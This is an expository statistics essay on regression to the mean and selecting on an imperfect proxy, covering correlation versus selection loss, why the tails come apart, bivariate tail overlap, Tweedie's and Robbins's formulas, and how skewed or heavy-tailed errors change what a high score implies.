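Healy and Goldstein show that people with a given score regress toward the mean, in standard units, if the average second measurement is a straight-line function of the first and the correlation is below 1. If the function is not a straight line, they write, "no general statement can be made". David Schmittlein argued in 1989 that regression does not always occur at every score. The Spanish test is a counterexample. If the people who scored 9 took a second test with a new, independent error, they would average 10, which is farther from the mean.

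Nesselroade, Stigler and Baltes (1980), in *Regression Toward the Mean and the Study of Change*, assume normal scores but note in a footnote that this assumption is unimportant if one only wants the best straight-line prediction. That prediction always regresses in standard units when the correlation is below 1. For someone who scored 9 on the Spanish test, it would be 8.8. But an employer would want to know the average second score of the people who scored 9, which is different from this prediction.

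They also correct the common misunderstanding that a selected group's average keeps falling towards the mean with each new test. In the classical model, where ability stays the same and each test has a new error, the average is expected to drop only once, because the good luck that helped the group get selected affected only the first test. If a group selected for scoring 2 standard deviations above the mean on the first test would average 1 on the second, it would also average 1 on every later test, rather than halving again to 0.5 on the third.

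There is one case in which every score regresses by the same proportion, whatever the shape of the distribution. Stigler (1997), in *Regression towards the mean, historically considered*, traces the verbal, geometric and mathematical versions of regression back to Galton, and this case has an especially short mathematical proof. Suppose the target and the error are independent and have the same distribution, with a finite mean. If they add up to u, nothing distinguishes one from the other, so they must have the same average. The two averages add up to u, and therefore

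E[V | U = u] = u/2

If the error averages zero and the target does not, the same rule applies to distances from the mean. This is why the nine applicants' expected abilities were halfway between their scores and 100. The Spanish test would follow the rule too if its errors were ±5 instead of ±1, because the errors would then vary around their mean exactly as the target does.

The distribution can be skewed or heavy-tailed, but the average may then be far from the value in most individual cases. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical follow-up to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, notes that when the target and the error are both heavy-tailed, a very high proxy value u usually comes almost entirely from one of them. About half of the top cases would then have a target value close to u, and the rest would have one far below it.

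A more general result is possible for whole groups. Samuels (1991), in *Statistical Reversion toward the Mean*, replied to Schmittlein that a similar effect, which she called "reversion", is much closer to universal. It concerns the average of the upper or lower part of a distribution. For two measurements that have the same distribution with mean μ, and the group whose first measurement is at least c, reversion means that

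μ ≤ E[second | first ≥ c] ≤ E[first | first ≥ c]

The right-hand inequality means that the group's average is no higher on the second measurement than on the first. This holds however the two measurements are related. If the group is the top 10% on the first measurement, its average on the second can't be higher than that of the top 10% on the second. Since the two measurements have the same distribution, the top 10% on each have the same average. The inequality holds even for the Spanish test. The people who scored 9 improve to an average of 10, but those who scored 11 fall to 10, so the group above the cutoff of 5 averages 10 both times.

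The left-hand inequality, under which the group's second measurements average at or above the overall mean, requires positive dependence, a tendency for high first measurements to go with high second ones. Without it, the inequality can fail. For example, opposite faces of a die add up to 7. If someone rolls many dice and picks out those showing a 5 or a 6, the top faces average 5.5 and the bottom faces average 1.5. The bottom average is below the top average, so the right-hand inequality holds, but it is also below the overall mean of 3.5, so the left-hand inequality fails.

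For a proxy and a target, the left-hand inequality corresponds to the claim that selecting on the proxy is no worse than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this when the error is independent of the target, by reversing the argument that opened this section. Among cases with a given error x, the selector keeps those whose target value is at least t − x, and dropping the lowest target values can't reduce their average.

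If a proxy's error is not independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy can do worse than selecting at random, even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose a test measures applicants with abilities of 100 and 110 exactly but gives those with ability 90 an error of +40 or −40, with equal probability. The error averages zero at every ability, so the test is unbiased. But only applicants with ability 90 can score above 120, so a school that sets its cutoff there will admit only the weakest applicants.

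## Does the correlation show how much is lost by not selecting on the target?

The correlation alone does not show how much is lost. When the target and the error are both normal, selecting on the proxy achieves a fraction of the available gain equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 means losing a fifth of the gain. With other distributions, selecting on a proxy with a correlation of 0.49 can lose nothing, while selecting on one with a correlation of 0.999 can lose a fifth. This is because the loss depends on which cases are selected, whereas the correlation measures how closely all the cases follow a straight line.

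### The best possible group

No group of a given size can have a higher average target value than the top group by target. Suppose a school has 100 places, and we compare the 100 most able applicants with any other group of 100. Applicants in both groups don't affect the comparison. The same number remain in each group, so we can pair each remaining member of the first with one of the second. Nobody outside the top 100 is more able than anyone in it, so in every pair the first group's member is at least as able as the second's. The shortfall from not selecting on the target therefore can't be negative, whatever the distributions and however the school chose the second group.

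The same pairs give the size of the shortfall:

shortfall = (share of places that go to the wrong people) × (average target gap within the pairs)

For the nine applicants, the test gave one of the three places to someone with ability 100 instead of someone with ability 110, so the average shortfall was a third of 10 points, the 3.3 points found earlier. The shortfall is zero if both rankings pick the same group, or if the groups differ only in people with equal target values. It can also be small when the proxy picks many of the wrong people, as long as they are nearly as good as the people they displace.

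### Three misleading correlations

Suppose the target has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the proxy is its cube, U = V³. Cubing doesn't change anyone's rank, so selecting on the proxy loses nothing at any cutoff. But the points on a graph of V³ against V lie on a curve, which lowers the correlation:

ρ = E[V⁴]/√E[V⁶] = 3/√15 = 0.775

A selector using the rule for the normal case would expect to lose more than a fifth of the possible gain. If the proxy were the fifth power of the target, the correlation would be only 0.49, but the loss would still be zero.

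Correlating ranks instead of values solves this problem, since the rank correlation is 1 in both cases. But the rank correlation can also be close to 1 when a test puts the top applicants in the wrong order. Suppose a test measures ability perfectly, except that a computer error shuffles the scores of the top 1% among themselves. The correlation between score and ability is still 0.999, and the rank correlation is 0.999999, because the error affects only 1% of applicants and changes their scores and ranks slightly relative to the full range.

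A school that admits the top 1% or more loses nothing, because the shuffled applicants all get in anyway. But a school that admits the top 0.1% is choosing at random from the top 1%, so its pupils will average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in ability instead of 3.37. In the earlier admissions example, where ability has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, this is 713 instead of 769. The ordinary test in that example, with a correlation of 0.8, would have given 715, so the test with the correlation of 0.999 is slightly worse for this school.

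A correlation does put a ceiling on the shortfall, but a loose one. If ρ is not negative and the selector takes the top fraction p, the shortfall is at most

√(2(1 − ρ²)/p)

standard deviations of the target. To derive this, measure both quantities in standard deviations from their means, and split the target into ρ times the proxy plus a leftover, W, with variance 1 − ρ². Replacing the ablest applicants with the top scorers can't lower the group's average score, so any loss must come from W. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far two groups of this size can differ on W.

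With a correlation of 0.999, the loss from selecting on the proxy instead of the target is at most 0.2 standard deviations at the top 10%, 0.63 at the top 1% and 2.0 at the top 0.1%. A near-perfect correlation therefore guarantees that the loss is small under mild selection, but not under strict selection. With a correlation of 0.8, the upper bound at the top 10% is 2.7 standard deviations, which is more than the gain from selecting on a normally distributed target itself.

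A proxy can also find the best case with no correlation at all:

| Target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The correlation here is exactly zero, because the last case offsets the downward trend in the first four. The case with the highest proxy value also has the highest target value. The top two cases by proxy have target values of 5 and 1, which average 3, the same as the expected average from choosing at random. The top three average 2.67, which is worse than random.

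All three of these proxies have errors that depend on the target, but the correlation is not a reliable guide to the loss even when the errors are independent of it. The nine applicants had independent errors and a correlation of 0.71. Selecting the top scorer lost none of the possible gain, while selecting the top three lost a third of it.

*Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), a chapter on measuring financial risk, describes linear correlation as a natural measure of dependence for elliptical distributions, including the normal. If the variances are finite, the correlation ρ is also the share of the gain from selecting on the target that a selector keeps when selecting on the proxy. For other distributions, a selector has to find out how the target varies among the cases with the highest proxy values.

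### Why the tails come apart

The people with the highest values of one quantity rarely have the highest values of another, even when the two are closely correlated. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives several examples. The average NBA basketball player is about 6 feet 7 inches (2.01 m) tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the league. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Scott Alexander's follow-up, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), adds data on grip strength and arm strength, which are strongly correlated. The person with the strongest arm in that data has a strong grip, but a couple of others have stronger grips.

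One possible explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm. For example, extremely tall players may be less agile. Lewis suspects that such trade-offs are common but finds it implausible that they explain every case, because the pattern appears almost everywhere. For instance, the smartest parents don't have the smartest children.

His more general explanation is that other factors also affect the outcome. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed, and suppose ten people in a population are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. These ten should be about average in conscientiousness as a group, and there is only a one in five chance that at least one of them is 2 standard deviations above the mean in it. But the same population has about 420 people between 3 and 4 standard deviations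 above the mean in intelligence, and about ten of those will be at least 2 standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness. By this calculation, the richest person has only about a 15% chance of being one of the ten most intelligent.

More intelligence never makes anyone poorer in this model. Intelligence is also a calibrated proxy for wealth if we measure wealth as the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, because conscientiousness averages zero at every level of intelligence. The wealthiest people can therefore differ from the most intelligent, even though intelligence does not overstate wealth on average.

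Lewis also explains the pattern by the shape of a scatter plot. The points for two correlated quantities tend to form an ellipse, and because its ends are rounded, the point farthest to the right is not the highest. A commenter on the post, candide iii, objects that this only restates the pattern and that the other factors alone explain it.

The objection is fair, but the presence of other factors isn't sufficient either. The number of people must also grow quickly as we move down from the top, as it does in a normal distribution. Suppose wealth is the sum of inheritance and conscientiousness, where conscientiousness is normally distributed but inheritance has a power-law tail, meaning that each doubling of the amount divides the number of people above it by roughly the same factor. The people with the very largest inheritances would then nearly always be the richest, even though the correlation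 between inheritance and wealth is below 1.

A third explanation in the post represents the two quantities as arrows and mistakenly equates the cosine of the angle between them with R², the share of variance that one explains in the other. The cosine is the correlation, whose square is R². In Lewis's example, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on a factor can expect to be only 2 above it on the outcome. This requires the factor to explain a quarter of the variance, not half. If it explained half, the expected outcome would be 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

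Lewis applies the idea to choosing charities. The charity with the highest estimate is probably not the best one, but it is still the best bet.

### How often does the top scorer come first on both?

If the proxy and target are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chance that the same one of two applicants is higher on both measures is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is two-thirds when the correlation is 0.5. The essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* uses simulations to find the correlation needed for a 50% chance that the top scorer is also the most able applicant. It is about 0.78 with ten applicants and about 0.91 with 100. A school that picks one applicant out of 100 using a test with a correlation of 0.8 will therefore usually miss the most able one.

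In the long run, this chance falls to zero as the number of applicants n grows, but more slowly than 1/n, the chance if the school picked someone at random. The essay's claim that it approaches 1/n is therefore too strong. In one set of the essay's simulations, for a correlation of about 0.25, the chance falls from 58% with two applicants to 11% with 20. Random choice would give 50% and 5%, so the test goes from slightly better than random to more than twice as good.

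### How much do the two top groups overlap?

The formal version of the claim about tails compares the top fraction p of people by proxy with the top fraction p by target. The overlap is the share of one group that also belongs to the other. Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, showed that if the proxy and target are jointly normal with any correlation below 1, the overlap approaches zero as p does. De Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, a review of later work, call this property asymptotic independence.

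The reason is that people with higher proxy values must exceed their expected target value by more to be as extreme on the target as on the proxy. In standard units, people with a proxy value of u have an average target value of ρu, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), so they must exceed that average by (1 − ρ)u. This gap grows with u, while the standard deviation stays the same. With a correlation of 0.8, someone at the proxy cutoff for the top 10% must be 0.43 of these standard deviations above the expected target value, and someone at the cutoff for the top 0.1% must be 1.03 above it.

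The table gives the calculated overlap for normal pairs at three levels of strictness. The last column gives the overlap for a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, with the same correlation, in the limit as the selected fraction shrinks to zero.

| Correlation | Top 10%, normal | Top 1%, normal | Top 0.1%, normal | Limit, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 5% | 31% |
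| 0.8 | 56% | 38% | 26% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 67% | 59% | 76% |

Under normality, the limit of the overlap is zero in every row, but the overlap approaches it very slowly when the correlation is high. With a correlation of 0.95, the top one in a million by proxy and by target still overlap by 43%. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) gives a coefficient of (1 + ρ)/2 for normal pairs, which implies that the overlap eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to p raised to the power (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Each tenfold cut in p then leaves about 46% of the previous overlap when the correlation is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.8 and 94% when it is 0.95. Only a perfect correlation prevents this decline, and *Generalised Covariances and Correlations* (2023) notes that the limit then jumps from 0 to 1.

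The proxy remains useful at the top, although the term "asymptotic independence" can suggest otherwise. If the proxy and the target were independent, the overlap would equal p. With a correlation of 0.8, the overlap is 5.6 times p at the top 10% and about 260 times p at the top 0.1%. As selection gets stricter, the test finds a smaller share of the very ablest people, but that share is a growing multiple of what random selection would find.

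For Student's t, the spread of target values grows with the proxy value, so some items with extreme proxy values still reach extreme target values by chance, and the overlap never vanishes. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* cites a proof that, among elliptical distributions, the overlap persists only when the tails follow a power law. It also notes that the correlation has no general relation to how often extremes occur together. For the t distribution in the table, the overlap approaches 12% even when the correlation is zero, whereas for a normal pair with a correlation of 0.95 it approaches zero.

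A larger overlap can come with a larger shortfall. Under both distributions, selecting on the proxy achieves 80% of the ideal gain when the correlation is 0.8. In the admissions example, a school that takes the top 1% under normality finds 38% of the right people and falls 43 points short in average ability. Under Student's t, it finds more than half of them but falls 65 points short, because ability varies much more within the top 1% and each mistake lowers the average by more.

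Under normality, the mistakes lose relatively little ability. At the top 0.1%, the school gives 74% of its places to the wrong applicants, but these applicants are on average only 73 points, or 0.9 standard deviations, less able than the people they displace. A school that wants the ablest applicants and can test them again can also select more people in the first round. With a correlation of 0.8, the top 1% by score includes 38% of the ablest 1%, while the top 10% includes about 91%.

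### Judging a proxy by the best performers

Regression also happens when selecting on the target. For any distribution, the ablest applicants can't have a higher average score than the same number of top scorers. The proof is the one about the best possible group, with the proxy and the target exchanged. In the normal case, if a group chosen for its target values averages k standard deviations above the mean on the target, it averages ρk standard deviations above the mean on the proxy.

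In the admissions example, the most able 1% of applicants have an average ability of 713. Their average score is also 713, because the test is unbiased and selecting on ability doesn't favor lucky applicants. But the top 1% by score have an average score of 767. The most able 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in ability but only 2.13 in score.

Lewis describes a similar pattern among the highest earners, whose cognitive ability he puts at 3 to 4 standard deviations above the mean, much less extreme than their wealth. Some of this gap comes from measuring both in standard deviations. Wealth is so skewed that the richest people are far more standard deviations above the mean than they could be on any normally distributed measure, however well it predicted wealth. Lewis acknowledges this problem for income and suggests comparing ranks instead.

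Someone who studies only the best performers can easily underrate a proxy. In the admissions example, 38% of the ablest 1% reach the cutoff for the top 1% of scores, compared with 1% of applicants in general. A study of only the ablest 1% would have no comparison group, so the 62% who score below the cutoff could make the test look poor. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against a related argument, that a trait can't matter much because the best performer isn't the person with the most of it. With enough people, this will happen even if the correlation is 0.9999.

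A school can also overrate a proxy in this way. Applicants who score 713 have an expected ability of 636, and only about 15% of them are among the ablest 1%. The rest come from the much larger number of less able applicants who did well on the day. But a school that learns that the ablest 1% have an average score of 713 might expect an applicant with that score to be one of them.

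## How do skewed distributions change the result?

Skew can make a high score more or less trustworthy, depending on whether the target or the error is skewed. If the target has a long upper tail, as incomes do, and the size of the error doesn't depend on the target, a very high score is more likely to be genuine than it would be if the target were normal. If the error has a long upper tail, a very high score is more likely to be luck. A selector can't distinguish these cases from the correlation alone. Two tests can both have a correlation of 0.71 with ability, yet a school that admits the top 1% by score can get 92% of the possible gain in ability with one test and only 38% with the other.

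When selecting the highest scores, the result depends mostly on how fast the upper tails thin out. Skew doesn't determine this, because it compares the two sides of a distribution. The upper tail can thin out slowly even if the distribution is symmetric, or stop abruptly even if it is skewed upward.

### Tweedie's formula

Müller, Abramson and Azari (2003), in *Nonparametric regression to the mean*, describe the problem of predicting a true value from a measurement that adds an error to it, which has a well-known solution in the normal case. If only the error is normal, and it is independent of the target, Tweedie's formula gives the answer for any distribution of the target:

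E[V | U = u] = u + σ² × s(u)

Here σ² is the variance of the error, and s(u) is the slope of the logarithm of the proxy's density at u, which is the proportional change in the height of the distribution per point. If each successive score has about 1% fewer applicants, s(u) is about −0.01. With an error variance of 900, the expected ability is then about 9 points below the score.

Tweedie's formula is named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, who never published it. Bradley Efron popularized it with *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), which notes that Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956.

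To derive the formula, consider how the number of people at a score changes as the score rises slightly. Someone with target value v reaches a score of u if their error is u − v. When u rises, the normal density of that error changes at a proportional rate of (v − u)/σ². This is positive for people whose ability is above u and negative for people whose ability is below it. The average of this rate over everyone who scores u is s(u), so

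s(u) = (E[V | U = u] − u)/σ²

and rearranging gives the formula.

Duke University's *The Regression Effect* attributes regression to the larger number of people near the average, as Galton did for heights. In an example from the online statistics course page *Regression Toward the Mean*, more people have true scores between 250 and 300 than between 200 and 250, so someone who scored 250 was probably unlucky.

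Tweedie's formula, which does not include the mean, quantifies this comparison. The result depends on whether more people are just below a given score or just above it, and by how much.

### How much to deduct from a high score

Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 100 and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 30. The reliability is 10,000/10,900, or 0.917, so the straight-line formula deducts 8.3% of a score's distance from the mean. That deduction is correct if the target is normal. The table compares the normal target with two skewed targets that have the same standard deviation, and therefore the same reliability and the same 0.96 correlation with the proxy.

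| Points above the mean | Deduction, normal target | Deduction, exponential target | Deduction, power-law target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| 400 | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| 800 | 66 | 9 | 4 |

Under a normal distribution, the percentage drop in the number of people per point grows steadily with distance from the mean, and so does the deduction. Under an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 100, the drop is 1% per point everywhere, so the deduction is 900 × 0.01 = 9 points at every score.

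In the tail of the table's power-law target, doubling a value divides the number of people above it by eight. The density at a value v falls at a proportional rate of 4/v, so the deduction is about 3,600/v. At 400 points above the mean, v is 573 and the deduction is about 6 points. Further out, the deduction shrinks towards zero, so a selector can use the highest scores with almost no adjustment.

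A selector who applies the straight-line formula to the exponential target will therefore overcorrect high scores. For someone who scores 400 points above the mean, the formula gives an expected target value 367 points above the mean, but the correct figure is 391.

The tail causes this effect, not the skew. A symmetric distribution that falls off exponentially on both sides, with the same standard deviation of 100, also has a constant deduction of about 13 points at high scores. Skew in the opposite direction makes the deduction larger than with a normal distribution.

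### Regression to the mode

Suppose most trainees nearly master a skill but a few lag far behind. Their abilities follow a reversed exponential distribution, with a maximum 100 points above the mean and a long tail below. The standard deviations are still 100 for ability and 30 for error.

Scores in this group become more common above the mean, up to a peak 62 points above it. For a trainee who scores 50 points above the mean, more people score just above than just below, so the trainee's expected ability is about 54 points above the mean, higher than the score. Even a trainee who scores at the mean has an expected ability 9 points above it. Beyond the peak, the correction is downward and large. For a score 100 points above the mean, it is 21 points, compared with 8 under the straight-line formula, because nobody's ability is more than 100 points above the mean.

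At least in these cases, the expected target is therefore closer to the mode, the most common score, than the score is. In *Regression to the mode*, Das and Mulder (1983) derive a general formula for repeated measurements and conclude that "regression to the mean" should be renamed accordingly. The two names are equivalent for a normal distribution, where the mean and the mode are the same. For upward-skewed targets such as incomes, the mode is usually below the mean, and people who score between the two tend to have target values even farther below the mean than their scores.

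The relevant mode is the peak of the scores, which can differ from the peak of the target. Among the trainees, the most common ability is the maximum, 100 points above the mean, while the most common score is only 62 points above the mean. Scores can also have several peaks, and Tweedie's formula then moves each score towards the side where nearby scores are more common.

These results need a normal error. Counts of events show how different the answer can be without one. Suppose patients have seizures at random, each at their own underlying monthly rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The target is a patient's underlying rate and the proxy is the number of seizures in one month. Robbins found that the expected rate for a patient with y seizures is

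(y + 1) × m(y + 1)/m(y)

where m(y) is the share of patients who had y seizures. In this example, each additional seizure makes a count a third less common, so the ratio m(y + 1)/m(y) is always 2/3. A patient who had one seizure has an expected rate of 1.33, and a patient who had eight has an expected rate of 6. The most common count is zero, but the patient with one seizure moves away from zero and towards the mean of 2.

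Here the target regresses exactly toward the mean and by a constant proportion, even though its distribution is strongly skewed. Chance variation in the counts is larger for patients with higher rates, which offsets the slower thinning of the tail. The counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which Senn (1990) also considers in *Regression*, in connection with regression to the mean in clinical trials.

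### Estimating the slope from the scores

A selector who uses Tweedie's formula needs only the scores and the error variance. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes the formula's use in genetics, where researchers test very many genetic variants for an association with a trait. To correct the overstatement in the largest estimated effects, one method sorts the estimates into intervals of equal width, uses these to estimate the density, and calculates the density's slope.

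A strict selector needs the slope at the top, where there are few cases to estimate it from. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026), which extends the method to cases with additional known characteristics, shows that any mistake in the slope carries over to the expected target, multiplied by the error variance. With an error variance of 900, getting the slope wrong by 0.01 shifts the estimate by 9 points, which is as large as the whole correction for the exponential target.

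Robbins's formula is fragile in the same way. If 13 patients had eight seizures and 9 patients had nine, the expected rate for those with eight is 9 × 9/13, or 6.2. If three more patients happened to have nine seizures, the estimate would jump to 8.3. According to *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (2025), the formula can perform very well after adjustments, including smoothing the estimates and forcing them to rise with the count.

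A similar constraint applies when the error is normal. The expected target then rises with the score at a rate equal to the variance of the target among people with that score, divided by the error variance. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out that this formula is an identity if the target has a genuine probability distribution. A variance can't be negative, so the expected target can't fall as the score rises, whatever the distribution of the target. A curve fitted to a histogram can easily imply that it does fall, but no distribution of the target could have produced such a curve, so the fit is wrong.

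### Lucky breaks and bad days

Suppose ability is normal and the error follows a shifted exponential distribution, which is skewed. The two are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 whether the error's long tail is on the high side or the low side.

If the error stretches upward, most applicants score slightly below their ability and a few get lucky breaks, for example because they had practised the exact questions that came up. An applicant with ability v who scores u has an error of u − v. Among those who score u, the relative frequency of ability v is the frequency of that ability times the frequency of that error:

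exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v))

As a function of v, this is proportional to exp(−(v − 1)²/2), a normal curve centred on 1. The error can't be below −1, so the curve stops at v = u + 1. Its average is

E[V | U = u] = 1 − φ(u)/Φ(u)

where φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u and Φ(u) is the share of the curve below u. The second term is always positive, so expected ability never reaches 1, however high the score. On the IQ scale, an applicant with a score of 300 would still have an expected IQ of no more than 115.

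If the error stretches downward, most applicants score slightly above their ability and a few have very bad days. The frequency of the error is now proportional to exp(u − v), and the curve is centred on −1 instead of 1. The error can't exceed +1, so only abilities of at least u − 1 are possible. The average is

E[V | U = u] = −1 + φ(u)/(1 − Φ(u))

For large u, the fraction is close to u + 1/u, so expected ability is close to u − 1 and rises nearly one for one with the score. The table compares both tests with a third test that has normal error with the same standard deviation.

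| Score | Expected ability, error stretches upward | Expected ability, normal error | Expected ability, error stretches downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.23 |

The two cases differ because extra points come mostly from whichever is less rare, extra luck or extra ability. With lucky breaks, each extra standard deviation of luck makes applicants rarer by the same factor, about 2.7, while for ability that factor keeps growing. Once ability is about 1 standard deviation above the mean, further luck is more common than further ability, so additional points on the test mostly reflect luck. With bad days, nobody can be lucky by more than 1 standard deviation, so a score of 4 guarantees an ability of at least 3.

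At a score of 1, the test with lucky breaks implies the highest ability of the three, because most people who take it are slightly unlucky and a moderately good score does not require a lucky break. A school that looked only at ordinary applicants might well prefer this test.

Strict selection works better when the error has a long lower tail than when it has a long upper tail. When the school selects the top 10%, it keeps 55% of the possible gain in ability if the error has a long upper tail, 71% if it is normal and 88% if it has a long lower tail. At the top 1%, the figures are 38%, 71% and 92%. When lucky breaks give the error a long upper tail, going from the top 10% to the top 1% raises average ability only from 0.97 to 1.00, while the average score keeps rising.

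*Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* credits Polson (1991) with a counterpart of Tweedie's formula for a normal target and an error of any shape. Swapping the roles of target and error in Tweedie's formula gives

E[V | U = u] = μ − τ² × s(u)

where μ and τ² are the mean and variance of the target. Expected ability now depends only on how fast the scores thin out. If they thin out by a constant factor, as they do at the top of the test with lucky breaks, expected ability levels off. Errors with heavier tails than the exponential make the scores thin out more and more slowly, so the expected target eventually falls.

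As with the target, the error's tail matters more than its skew. An error that is exponential in both directions is not skewed, but it also puts a ceiling on expected ability, at 1.41 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1. An error can also be skewed upward without creating a ceiling. Suppose the test adds 2 points for one applicant in five, at random, and subtracts half a point from everyone else. The error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, but it can't exceed 2, so someone who scores 5 must have an ability of at least 3.

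Some skewed errors become symmetric on another scale. If an estimate of a company's value is equally likely to be double or half the truth, the error is skewed in dollars but symmetric in logarithms. *Tweedie's Formulae and Diffusion Generative Models Beyond Gaussian* (2026) gives a version of Tweedie's formula for estimates whose error is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is normal. In the paper's simulated example with 500 values, taking logarithms and using the ordinary formula works better than this version when the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of about 0.3 or more, which corresponds to a typical error of at least 35%.

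The result is then an expected logarithm, and converting it back gives a typical value instead of an average. A selector who cares about total value, such as an investor, needs the average, which is higher because a few very large values raise it.

### When a few people account for most of the value

An upward-skewed target can also increase the shortfall. Suppose a firm wants to hire people who will bring in a lot of revenue, and revenue is lognormal, with V = exp(Z) and Z standard normal. Average revenue is √e, or about 1.65, while half of all candidates bring in less than 1. The firm selects on a normally distributed test score, U, whose correlation with Z is ρ = 0.5.

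Among candidates who score u standard deviations above the mean, Z is normal with mean ρu and variance 1 − ρ². The exponential of a normal quantity averages exp(mean + variance/2), so

E[V | U = u] = exp(ρu + (1 − ρ²)/2)

To find the average for the top fraction p, with a cutoff of z, we multiply this by the normal density φ(u), add up over all scores above z and divide by p. Multiplying φ(u) by exp(ρu) shifts the normal curve to the right by ρ and scales it by exp(ρ²/2). The two exponents then add up to 1/2, which gives

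average revenue = √e × Φ(ρ − z)/p

Setting ρ = 1 gives the average for selection on revenue. For the top 1%, z is 2.326, so the average would be 1.65 × 0.0924/0.01 = 15.2 if the firm selected on revenue and 1.65 × 0.0339/0.01 = 5.6 if it selected on the test. Compared with random hiring, selecting on revenue would gain 13.6 and selecting on the test would gain 3.9, which is 29% as much.

| Fraction hired | Average revenue if selected on revenue | Average revenue if selected on the test | Share of the possible gain |
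|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 6.4 | 3.6 | 41% |
| Top 1% | 15.2 | 5.6 | 29% |
| Top 0.1% | 30.2 | 7.9 | 22% |

On the logarithmic scale, the test captures 50% of the possible gain at every cutoff, as in the normal case. The firm hires the same people on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change anyone's rank. But on the original scale, the best candidates bring in so much more than the merely good ones that replacing a few of them loses most of the gain.

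The correlation between the test and revenue itself is 0.38, lower than 0.5, because revenue is a curved function of Z. The rule that the share of the gain equals the correlation still fails with this lower figure. The test captures slightly more than 38% of the gain at the top 10%, and much less at the top 1%.

The loss is smaller when the skew is milder. If the logarithm of revenue had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, selecting the top 1% of scorers would capture 37% of the possible gain. The test is worth using even with the stronger skew, because the top 1% of scorers bring in 3.4 times as much as randomly chosen candidates, and stricter selection keeps raising the average.

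The exponential target from earlier was also skewed upward, but its shortfall was small. With a standard deviation of 100 for the target and 30 for the error, selecting the top 1% on the target gives a gain of 461 points over the population average. Selecting on the proxy gives 4.5 points less, which is still 99% of the gain, compared with 96% for a normal target with the same correlation.

In the exponential example, the error is as large for someone at the top as for anyone else, and it becomes small compared with the differences between people at the top. But in the revenue example, the uncertainty grows in proportion to the expected value. Among candidates with the same test score, however high, the standard deviation of revenue is slightly larger than the average revenue.

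## When does stricter selection on the proxy stop helping?

Stricter selection stops helping when further gains on the proxy come from error instead of the target. If the error is independent of the target, this depends on how quickly larger errors become rare. A higher cutoff always raises the average target value if they become rare at an increasing rate, as normal errors do. If the rate decreases instead, the average can fall back to its value under random selection. It can fall below that if the error depends on the target.

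### Who drops out when the cutoff rises?

Suppose a school raises the cutoff t on its test. An applicant with ability v passes only if the test error is at least t − v, so weaker applicants need larger errors. If large errors thin out faster than small ones, the higher cutoff removes a larger share of the weak applicants who had passed than of the able ones, and average ability rises. If large errors thin out more slowly, the reverse happens and average ability falls.

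The table shows how many times as likely an applicant 1 standard deviation above the mean in ability is to pass as an applicant 1 standard deviation below it. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 1, the same as ability. Power-law errors exceed twice a given size one-eighth as often as they exceed that size.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations of ability | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
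|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 118 | 7.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 590 million | 7.4 | 1.8 |

With power-law errors, a test with a very high cutoff selects almost at random, because the slightly larger error a weaker applicant needs to pass is hardly rarer than the error an abler applicant needs. But the abler applicant always needs less luck and so is at least as likely to pass. If the error is independent of ability, selection therefore does no worse on average than random choice.

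That guarantee covers everyone above a cutoff, not the people with one particular score. In the earlier example, where the test occasionally adds 40 points, an applicant who scored 130 had an ability of only 90.

If an independent error meets the stronger condition of having a log-concave density, a higher score never implies a lower expected target, whatever the distribution of the target. A density is log-concave if its logarithm, drawn as a curve, never bends upward. Beyond the peak, each further point of error therefore makes errors rarer by at least as large a factor as the point before.

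To see why, compare two abilities, v₁ and a higher one, v₂. Among people who score u, the ratio of the abler group to the weaker group is

(ratio in the population) × f(u − v₂)/f(u − v₁)

Raising u increases both groups' errors by the same amount. The abler group's error is smaller, so under log-concavity its density is multiplied by a factor at least as large as the less able group's. The ratio of the abler group to the less able group therefore never falls. This holds for every pair of abilities, so expected ability can't fall.

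Normal, uniform and exponential densities are log-concave, but lognormal, power-law and Student's t densities are not. No weaker condition on the error's density would work for every target. If the logarithm of the density bends upward somewhere, the ratio above falls for some pair of abilities. In a population with only those two abilities, a higher score would sometimes mean a lower expected ability.

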